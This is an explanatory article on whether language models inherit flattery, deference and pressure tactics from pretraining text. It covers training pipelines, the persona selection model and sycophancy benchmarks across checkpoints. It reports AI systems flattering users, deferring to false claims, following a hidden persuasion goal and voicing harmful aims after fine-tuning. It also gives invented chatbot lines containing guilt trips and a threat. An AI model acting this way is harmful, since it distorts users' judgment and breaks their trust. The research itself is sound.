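# Manipulative dispositions that language models inherit from pretraining on human text

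## What are base models, and what would it mean for one to inherit manipulation?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train these models in stages. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, which fits the model to trillions of tokens of existing text. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

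A base model is trained to predict text written mostly by people, including messages in which they flatter their bosses, threaten their neighbors and plead with their exes. The question is whether the model learns a tendency to manipulate people in the same ways, and whether that tendency persists in the assistant that developers build from the model.

### The training stages

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the clearest view of the pipeline comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate versions of the models for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

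Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76% of the mix came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code, with mathematics and Wikipedia making up most of the rest. Filters took out spam, adult sites, duplicates and pages in other languages than English. An advice column that quotes a mother-in-law's guilt-tripping letter can pass all of those filters. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, … the training procedure adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

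loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or kind.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the text. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, a richer mix of mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, much of it machine-generated. The team included instruction-style examples (about 6% of the mix) and worked reasoning (another 8%) to prepare the model for later training. A modern base model has usually seen a fair number of requests paired with helpful answers, so its habits may not come only from ordinary human writing. A short extra phase on long documents completed the base model, which took over 90% of the project's computing power to build.

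Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns by imitation, but from example conversations. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.3 million of them, and other language models wrote most of the responses.

Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between outputs rather than from examples to imitate. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second model (the "reward model") learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes using this method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes less compute, skips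 the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The preferences don't have to come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team took the preferred responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one, assuming the large model's would be better.

Other reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a scorer gives each a reward r. For mathematics and code the scorer is a program that checks the answer; for open-ended chat, Olmo 3 used another language model as a judge. Each response then gets an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average:

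Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip the preference training stage.

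### From continuing a document to answering a question

Nothing in pretraining marks a line of text as a request. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old, GPT-3, a base model, might continue with similar assignments about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The model continues the line as if it were on a random web page, where it could easily be one item in a list of such assignments.

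One can get an answer without changing the model by changing the document it continues. Suppose the document is a transcript in which a "User" asks for things and an "Assistant" provides them, with the Moon question as the User's next turn, and the text stops just after the label "Assistant". The most likely continuation is now a short explanation for a child.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted a base model with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, and got a usable assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided harmful behavior anyway. The team attributed this to the personality that the prompt had set up.

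Base models simulate less admirable characters in the same way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and David sends a lukewarm reference that nearly ends her chances. To write that passage, the base model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues call such simulated characters personas, and they hypothesize that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

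### The behaviors at issue

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. An invented line for each behavior:

- Flattery: "You obviously have a gift for business."
- Deference, after the user has mentioned that he considers restaurants a safe bet: "Yes, restaurants are among the safer investments."
- Capitulation, after the chatbot has called the plan risky and the user has answered only that it isn't: "You're right, I'm sorry, the risk is small."
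- Guilt-tripping, when the user says he will ask his bank: "After everything we've worked through together, you'd rather trust a stranger?"
- A threat: "If you close this chat, your wife will hear about the loan."
- An emotional appeal: "Picture your friend's face when you tell him no."

Researchers group the first three under sycophancy, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes as a tendency to flatter and affirm the user and to mirror the user's beliefs, even false ones. The rest are forms of pressure, which is meant to change what the user thinks or does rather than adapt the model's answer to the user.

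Manipulation can be described as influence that works by bypassing or distorting a person's judgment. This working description follows *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the listener gets facts and reasons and can reject them if they don't hold up. The study looks for eight cues of manipulation, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Whether manipulation also requires intent is disputed, but the definition the study uses includes the word "deliberately".

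The six behaviors fit this description to different degrees, and guilt-tripping is the clearest case. An emotional appeal can be fair, since the user may want to weigh the friend's real disappointment. An open threat leaves the user's judgment intact but makes one of his options worse, so it is closer to coercion, which Akbulut and colleagues treat separately. Sycophancy also distorts judgment, though it looks harmless by comparison, because false praise and false agreement leave people surer of themselves than they should be. Yang and colleagues cite research in which talking to sycophantic models made people more overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

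### Representing, being able, tending

Discussions of manipulative AI often conflate three claims. A model represents manipulation if its internal activity differs between a guilt trip and a plain request. Any model that predicts novels well needs to do this, and so does any model that helps a user recognize a manipulative partner. A model is able to manipulate if it can write a convincing guilt trip on request, such as for a screenplay. It has a disposition to manipulate only if it produces guilt trips across a range of situations in which nobody asked for them.

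In an experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants discussed public policy with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. When its instructions told it to use specific manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When the instructions gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive people or make things up, 8.8% did. The 30.3% figure mostly reflects ability and obedience, while the 8.8% figure is closer to a measure of disposition. Even the lower figure overstates what ordinary users would encounter, because they don't give the model a hidden goal.

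*CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 multi-turn scenarios and found that the models with the highest general ability were mostly also the ones that manipulated most. GPT-5.4 was the exception. It was highly capable but fell outside the high-manipulation group, so a model's ability does not by itself determine its tendency to manipulate.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. Write σ for the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A standard model of ability gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, meaning a systematic tendency, they multiply two such curves:

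P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

The product is a hill-shaped curve, so success is likely when the tendency θ lies between b_low and b_high and less likely on either side. Deference fits this pattern. The right amount is somewhere in between, because a model that never moves toward the user's view cannot take a correction and one that always does is useless as an adviser. For threats to users, the right amount is presumably none.

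A disposition should also be fairly consistent from one situation to the next. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found this consistency in the traits they tested, such as risk aversion. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted how models behaved on new tasks. Manipulation seems much less consistent. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments, from negotiations to office-style workflows. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The models were finished products, not base models, but the result is a reason to distrust any single test. A "manipulative disposition" may turn out to be several narrow habits, each with its own triggers.

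Base models make "unasked" hard to define, because they continue whatever text they are given. If the text is a thriller and the next paragraph contains a threat, the model is just predicting well. A neutral prompt is more informative, such as a plain question followed by a space for the answer, with no hint of a manipulative speaker. If the model's answers to such prompts contain flattery or pressure more often than the situation calls for, it has a manipulative disposition in a meaningful sense. The disposition is inherited if it came from the text the model learned to predict.

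### Why the origin matters

One explanation for why an assistant flatters its users is that its training rewarded flattery. People like praise, so they may rank flattering answers higher, and preference training then teaches the model to flatter. According to Yang and colleagues, most earlier research on sycophancy points to this explanation. If rewards are the only cause, the remedy is better rewards, for instance from a judge that marks down empty praise.

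If a model learns manipulation by imitating human text, better rewards may not be enough to prevent it. A developer could remove every incentive to flatter, or skip preference training altogether, and still end up with a model that flatters because it learned the habit in pretraining. Developers would then have to change the pretraining text or use later training to counteract the habit. Yang and colleagues add that responsibility also shifts from users' preferences to the developers who chose the training data. This shift is smaller than it sounds, since developers also decide whose preferences to collect and how to use them.

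The two explanations can both be true of the same model. *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", and the advantage formula shows why. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt, one of them flattering, and the judge gives that one 0.9 and the others 0.5. The average is 0.55, so the flattering answer has an advantage of +0.35 and becomes more likely, while the others have an advantage of −0.05. If none of the eight had flattered and all had scored 0.5, this prompt would have taught the model nothing about flattery. So imitation can provide the first few instances and rewards can turn them into a habit, in which case fixing the rewards would stop the growth but leave the original rate unchanged. But over many rounds, small rewarded changes can also add up to behavior that almost never occurred at the start, so a trait in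 a finished assistant does not prove that pretraining put it there.

Separating the two requires comparing the same model before and after each training stage. Users of a commercial assistant cannot do this because they see only the end product, but researchers can do it with the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 and a few other open models.

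## How can learning to predict text teach a model to flatter or pressure people?

Suppose a manager emails her staff a poem she has written for the company newsletter. Across many such emails in the training text, 70% of the replies praise the poem and 30% do not. The pretraining loss determines how much praise a model learns to predict. Write q for the share of replies with praise and p for the probability that the model assigns to praise. Leaving aside the exact wording, the average loss per reply is

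L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p, the model's predicted probability of praise, equals q, the frequency of praise in the training text. For q = 0.7, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.69 at p = 0.5. A model that almost never predicts praise, with p = 0.05, has a loss of 2.11, and training would raise p.

The same average splits into two parts:

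L(p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the human replies are, and no model can reduce it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human frequencies, and it is zero only when they match. Training lowers this divergence, which moves the model toward writing as people do, manipulation included. If the staff praise bad poems as often as good ones, the model learns to do the same.

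A language model only approximately matches the distribution of human text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes it as a smoothed version of that distribution. Because of the smoothing, what a model learns in one context carries over to similar ones. A model that learned from text praising managers' poems can therefore also praise a poem that a user pastes in, even if nobody has posted that poem before.

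### How context narrows the set of speakers

If the corpus also includes the staff's private messages to each other, the same poem may get a much cooler reception there. The model needs different predictions for the two settings, and often the text doesn't state which setting it belongs to. A good predictor then behaves roughly as if it averaged over the possibilities:

p(reply | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) · p(reply | s, context)

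Here s stands for a kind of speaker or setting.

Say a user writes: "Seed oils are poisoning us. Should I stop cooking with canola?" All the numbers that follow are invented. The first sentence makes it 80% likely that the text comes from a forum where people distrust seed oils. On such forums 90% of replies tell people to stop, and elsewhere 30% do. The predicted rate of agreement is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

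The 80% can come from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all threads about canola are on distrustful forums, and a post that opens with this opinion is four times as common there as elsewhere. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%. Without an opinion from the user, the odds would have stayed even and the predicted rate of "stop" would have been 60%. If the user had opened with "Seed oils are fine" and the odds had been 1 to 4, the rate would have been 42%. The model can therefore defer to users without any aim to please them, since its predicted rate of "stop" varies by 36 percentage points, from 42% to 78%, with the user's opinion, though the facts about canola oil are the same in all three cases.

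The people on this forum are there because they sincerely agree with each other, so they aren't flattering anyone either. A corpus with no flatterers in it could still teach a model to defer, simply because like-minded people gather in the same places. Real flattery, like the praise for the manager's poem, adds to this effect.

The way a program uses the model's probabilities to pick words can exaggerate the effect. If it draws at random according to those probabilities, 78% of the answers agree. If it always takes the most probable token and the answer depends on an opening "Yes" or "No", every answer agrees.

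A model can produce a threat in the same way, without needing any interest in how the victim responds. For example, a passage might describe a man laying an envelope of photographs on a councilman's desk and the councilman reaching for the phone. The photographs make the passage much more likely to come from a thriller than from a memoir of local government, and the man more likely to be a blackmailer than a photographer. Blackmailers in thrillers usually explain what will happen if the victim calls the police, so the model assigns most of the probability to a threat, even though threats are rare in the corpus as a whole. If the envelope contained planning applications, a threat would be far less likely.

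### From simulated authors to the Assistant

Researchers have developed this picture into a general account of language models, in which the model simulates characters and the chatbot is one of them. Andreas gave an early version of this account, along with an experiment on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 short articles with no author labels.

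The network's output as a whole was as contradictory as the encyclopedia, but individual articles were more consistent. About a third of the articles fitted the first kind of author, and another third fitted the second. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at an article's fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first kind, the network produced that kind of author's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to infer the kind of author because this helped it predict what came next.

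Real authors are much messier than these, and Andreas stresses that real models only partly infer an author's beliefs and goals. But he argues that web text has a similar structure. People form intentions based on their beliefs and desires, then write something, and the model gets only the writing. A salesman's wish to close a deal is one of the hidden causes of what he writes, so tracking that wish helps the model predict his words, as with David's ambition in the story about the job reference.

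Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus described a model as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopted these terms and illustrated them with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that has "thought of" an object answers yes or no until the player gives up, then names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it had not settled on one beforehand. In their view, the chatbot has not settled on a single character either. At any point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some out.

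This explains how a chatbot can take on a role its developer did not intend. The developer's opening description of a friendly assistant is short, and the exchange with the user extends or overrides it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that love triangles are common in fiction, so with a suitable lead-in the chatbot begins to play the rejected lover. It can also play an AI that attacks people to protect itself, since science fiction has many of these. Characters in both roles typically use guilt trips and threats.

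The essay *the void* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, starts from the point that the Assistant is an odd character to simulate, because early training data contained hardly any examples of it. Developers asked models to continue a script about a helpful AI and left most of its personality blank. The essay suggests that the main qualities of today's assistants were either chosen by people early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or arose as models filled in what nobody had specified. A short description leaves out details such as how an assistant should react when a nervous user shows it a bad business plan. The closest examples in human text are the reactions of friends, colleagues and salespeople, many of whom would be encouraging.

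Marks and colleagues, who credit all of these writers, gave the account its current name, the persona selection model. It makes two central claims:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas based on the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data.
2. Post-training refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant, and this is mainly what users interact with.

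The second claim leads to a prediction about training. When developers train a model to give output y to input x, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond to x with y. They expect the Assistant to become more like that character in other ways too. In its strictest form, the idea is that training works like Bayes' rule:

p_new(s) ∝ p_old(s) · p(y | x, s)

After training on insecure code that nobody had asked for, models also began to say they wanted to harm people. One explanation is that training a model on a response favors every character who would give it, including malicious ones. The change did not occur when the prompts in the training examples explicitly requested insecure code, presumably because writing it on request is no sign of malice. By the same reasoning, training a model to call a dull business plan brilliant should favor every character who would do so,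 including those who flatter people to get something from them.

Some evidence for the persona selection model comes from human or fictional habits that post-training had little reason to teach. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a cliché of stories about dangerous AI. The second example is weaker evidence of a disposition because the researchers' sentence had already introduced a hidden goal, while the sugar answer came from an ordinary question.

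Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They consider the strict Bayesian version too strong, and they expect that much more post-training could produce goal-directed behavior that comes from no persona. Whether a model already has aims apart from its personas is a separate dispute. Explaining flattery and pressure requires only the weaker claim that the Assistant draws on characters from the pretraining text.

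### How much manipulation is in the training text?

Nobody seems to have published a count of flattery, guilt-tripping or threats in a pretraining corpus. The closest figures come from audits that sort web pages by type. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives figures, based on automatic labels, for the English part of HPLT, a large public collection of web text. Advertisements and commercial sites contained 421 billion tokens, about 15% of the sum of the nine main categories, although some pages count in more than one. Opinionated writing, including reviews and sermons, contained 416 billion, and discussion forums contained 314 billion.

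The 15% is a poor estimate of sales pressure. Many advertisements only list a product and its price, and plenty of selling happens on blogs and forums. Developers also filter their data more heavily than this version of HPLT was filtered.

Myntti and colleagues then trained a small model on each category and gave every model standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on advertisements scored among the worst, while the one trained on opinion came fourth among the 12 models trained on particular kinds of text. A developer who chooses data by test scores therefore has a reason to drop advertisements and keep opinion pieces. None of the tests measured flattery or pressure, so choosing data this way could change a model's manipulative habits without anyone noticing.

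A second audit, *Organize the Web* by Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by topic and format. The formats include product pages, spam and advertisements, user reviews, comment sections and creative writing. These categories don't show whether a text is manipulative, since a comment section may contain threats or thanks for a recipe. But the same method could be used to count manipulative text. Large models labeled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the whole corpus. Labeling instructions for manipulation would be difficult to write, because tactics such as guilt trips are harder to define than page formats.

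Researchers who study manipulative language directly work with much smaller collections. For *Lumen* (2021), coders marked cues of influence, such as appeals to authority and blame or guilt, in 2,771 deceptive, hyperpartisan or mainstream texts. Only 2% of the texts had no cue, but the list of cues includes an objective tone, so a sober news report would count as having one. A more informative figure is the 19% of texts that combined authority, blame or guilt, and an objective tone. Because the collection includes deceptive and hyperpartisan texts by design, these percentages can't be used to estimate how common the cues are on the web.

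*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) noted that no existing dataset labeled both rational persuasion and manipulation, and proposed building one from Reddit debates. *IMPACTeen* (2026) has since covered persuasion and manipulation in conversations among teenagers. Datasets like these can help train a manipulation detector, but they do not show how common manipulation is in the text that models learn from.

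Even an exact count of the manipulative text in the training data would be of limited use, because the training loss depends on how often text appears in a given context. A threat can be rare overall and still be the most likely next line in a thriller scene. A useful audit would count what people do in the situations that chatbots face, such as how often they give an honest opinion of a friend's novel when asked for one. If they seldom do, a model can learn to flatter novelists from a small fraction of its data.

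### The objection that agreement is just accurate prediction

One can object that none of this is sycophancy. If 78% of replies to such a post do agree with it, a base model that predicts 78% has made no mistake. Calling agreement sycophantic assumes that the answer was supposed to be true, but the base model's task was to continue a document. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model has no authentic voice behind its characters, and Andreas sees no reason to expect a consistent belief from a model trained on people who disagree. On this view, agreeing with the user doesn't misrepresent the model's own opinion, because it has none.

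This is largely right as a description of base models, and it affects how to read experiments. When researchers put an opinion into a base model's prompt and the answer moves toward that opinion, they are partly measuring how well the model predicts who talks to whom.

These predictions become a problem when developers use them to build an assistant. Someone who asks an assistant about canola oil wants to know whether to stop using it, not what a forum would say. But Marks and colleagues point out that an assistant made by prompting a base model is still predicting text, in a context that makes helpful replies more likely. That context includes the user's opinion, which can also affect which replies are likely.

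The earlier arithmetic also works here, again with invented numbers. Suppose the label "Assistant" makes the speaker 70% likely to be a careful expert and 30% likely to be an obliging service agent. The expert says "stop" 10% of the time, whatever the user believes. The agent says it 30% of the time when the user gives no opinion and 90% of the time when the user has called seed oils poison. The rate of "stop" is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 16% without the opinion and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% with it. The assistant is more reliable than the forum, but a stated opinion still more than doubles the rate, and the fact that prediction caused the answer doesn't help a user who gives up canola for no good reason.

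Developers can try to specify a better speaker. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they had learned the common misconceptions more accurately. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, 58% were truthful. When it contained examples full of conspiracy theories, fewer than 20% were. The choice of speaker therefore matters a great deal, but even with the professor prompt, 42% of answers were not truthful. TruthfulQA measures repeated falsehoods rather than deference to a user, so its results apply to deference only by analogy.

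*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support. Every base model in the study deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims in the same order as the assistants later built from it. We would expect this if the assistants had kept the base model's predictions about whom people tend to believe, though a shared ranking doesn't prove a shared mechanism.

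## Do base models flatter and defer before any training on rewards?

Base models defer to opinions and claims in their prompts before any training on rewards, though how much they defer varies a lot between models. They flatter less than the assistants built from them. Whether they give up an answer when a user objects depends on what the user says and how researchers run the test. Researchers have disputed these results since 2022, partly because they use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviors.

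### Early results from three companies

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, asked Anthropic models questions about politics, philosophy and research on language processing. Each prompt began with a short biography of the user. In one example, a woman says that she teaches linguistics and believes larger models will never understand language, then asks whether they will and offers two answers. Neither answer is objectively right, so a model with no tendency to agree should match the user's view about 50% of the time. The large models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), strongly preferred the user's view. The rate was similar after any number of steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), including zero. The team's explanation is that people on the internet often talk to others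 who share their views.

nostalgebraist, who later wrote *the void*, found this hard to believe of a base model. The prompt contained no information about the Assistant's opinions, so a model that predicts well should have been unsure what the Assistant would answer. In 2023 the blogger reran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and got rates close to chance: 53.7% for davinci, a version of GPT-3, and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002. In an earlier run, two models that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback had scored 93% and 95%. A commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported 56.7% on 1,000 questions.

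On Ethan Perez's account, Anthropic's "zero steps" model was a true base model. In related work, the company had started RLHF from a model already fine-tuned to act as if its prompt contained the 14 invented conversations of Askell and colleagues. If Perez and colleagues had done the same, the agreement could have come from the assistant in those conversations and not from pretraining. But when nostalgebraist asked about this, Perez replied that the paper used no such step, before RLHF or otherwise.

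Two differences in method also failed to explain the difference in results. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the user's view was the more probable answer, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. A model that gives the user's view a 60% probability on every question scores 100% by counting and 60% by averaging, but the OpenAI results barely changed when nostalgebraist computed both. Ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is", as Anthropic had done, didn't explain the difference either. It moved davinci up to 56.7% and davinci-002 down to 52.6%. The remaining possible explanation is the training text, which neither company has published. Perez also conceded that his team had tried only one basic prompt, and that others might give different results.

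Google's PaLM base models behaved more like Anthropic's. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same three sets of questions on them. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. When the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt, the models no longer favored the answers that matched it, so the opinion was causing the agreement. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply be better at telling which option fits the user's biography.

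They also tested versions of PaLM after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions. At 8 billion parameters, the tuned model repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model. Because this training used no rewards, the result suggested that instruction tuning could be a third origin of the behavior, besides pretraining and RLHF. Few researchers followed this up until they could test models at every stage of training.

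### Three benchmarks at every training stage

Yang and colleagues did this for three open model families: Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters; Tülu 3 with 8 billion, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model; and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, from the company Hugging Face. They used three benchmarks, whose scores need different baselines:

- The opinion questions of Perez and colleagues, on which 50% is neutral.
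- SycEval, which measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. Another model, GPT-5.5, wrote rebuttals that argued for a wrong answer with invented support. A model that always kept its correct answers would score 0%. Yang and colleagues report no human score.
- ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. A judge model checks whether the response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Some of the questions come from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The baseline is a set of human answers that the same judge scored. In the original study, as Yao and colleagues recount, 11 finished models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did.

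The scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
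| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On the opinion questions, all three base models scored between 71% and 73% for agreement, where 50% is neutral. The final models scored about twice as far above 50%. The base models still showed much more agreement than nostalgebraist found in OpenAI's older models, though that test used only the questions about language research.

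ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring flattery. Most of the increase it measured came from supervised fine-tuning, which added at least 27 points in every model family. After this stage, models validated the user's feelings and avoided direct guidance much more often. The base models already commonly accepted the user's premise.

On SycEval, by contrast, the base models gave up the most correct answers. The prompts may explain part of this. Finished models received the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message, while base models received a transcript ending with the label "Revised Answer:", after which a changed answer is the likely continuation. SmolLM3 also went through a stage of reasoning training between its base version and SFT. Its score fell to 24.5% after that stage, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. Because the rate changed so much during later training, it can't simply reflect a habit carried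 over from pretraining.

Preference training raised the score in 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other 5. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and the table supports this conclusion, with some caveats. They note that after SFT, models already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. But they calculated that share from a baseline of 0%, even for the opinion questions, where 50% is neutral. Measured from 50%, the share for Tülu 3 falls from 92% to 83%.

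Reinforcement learning with checkable answers also trains on rewards, and Olmo 3's largest increase on the opinion questions, 11.7 points, came in that stage, its last. Language models that had gone through preference training also wrote much of the SFT data, so the preferences of earlier users may have had an indirect influence.

### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues then tried to find which training data encouraged the behavior. They gave each final model 450 opinion questions, each followed once by the answer that agreed with the user and once by the other answer. They took the difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases and averaged it across the questions. This average is a direction in activation space that should correspond to agreeing with the user.

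To check it, they added this direction to the activations while the models responded to 20 prompts from users with mistaken beliefs. A judge model scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. It hardly rose for Olmo 3, from 27.2 to 28.0, but subtracting the direction lowered the average to 16.2.

Next, they ran samples of the training data through each model and measured how far the activations pointed in this direction, with zero as the average. Pretraining text scored lowest in every family, at −0.069 for SmolLM3, −0.077 for Olmo 3 and −0.034 for Tülu 3. The SFT data scored +0.025, +0.052 and +0.014, and the preference data +0.025, +0.066 and +0.001. Preference data was not consistently more sycophantic per example than SFT data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples.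 In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

These scores point to SFT more than pretraining but don't rule pretraining out, and Yang and colleagues recommend starting with both. The team scored only the assistant's turns in conversations but all of the pretraining text, so the direction may partly measure whether a text sounds like a chatbot. The highest-scoring datasets often described named people and used words such as "glad" and "pleased". Yang and colleagues call the scores suggestive, not proof of cause.

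### Gap, push and flip

A model can change its answer because the user's claim influenced it strongly or because it only slightly preferred its original answer. Yao and colleagues separated these two causes in tests of 13 checkpoints on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The checkpoints came from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Two of the lineages share a base model, so the study covers four base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

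Each question appeared once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The team read the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters. Write p₀ for the probabilities without the sentence and p for those with it. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push is the part of the lead that the sentence takes away:

gap₀ = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

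gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap₀ − gap

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable one. This requires a push at least as large as gap₀.

In an example with invented probabilities, a model asked for the capital of Kazakhstan gives Astana 60% and Almaty 30%, so gap₀ = log(60/30) = 0.69. Asked for the capital of Australia, it gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 1%, so gap₀ = log(95/1) = 4.55. Each time, the user suggests the wrong city with a push of 2, which divides the odds in favor of the model's own answer by e², or about 7.4.

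For Kazakhstan, the gap falls to −1.31, so the answer changes to Almaty, which is now 3.7 times as likely as Astana. For Australia, the gap falls only to 2.55, which leaves Canberra almost 13 times as likely as Sydney. A researcher who counted changed answers would call the model sycophantic about Kazakhstan and robust about Australia, although the user had the same influence on both.

The same thing can happen between two versions of a model. Post-training made the preferred answer's lead over the alternatives 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the lineage and the questions, while accuracy usually changed much less. The finished models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when a claim came with the question, even though the claims pushed them no less. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

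De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, split flips into the same two parts for 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They too found that instruction tuning mainly increased the model's initial lead. Small tuned models sometimes flipped more than their base versions, while large ones usually flipped less, so two teams testing models of different sizes can reach opposite conclusions about instruction tuning.

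### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues compared the sources to which base models defer, using ten pairs of sentences, such as a professor's statement and one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the sentence that swayed the base model more also swayed the model more after post-training. Both base models and the assistants built from them were swayed more by the user's insistence than by a professor's.

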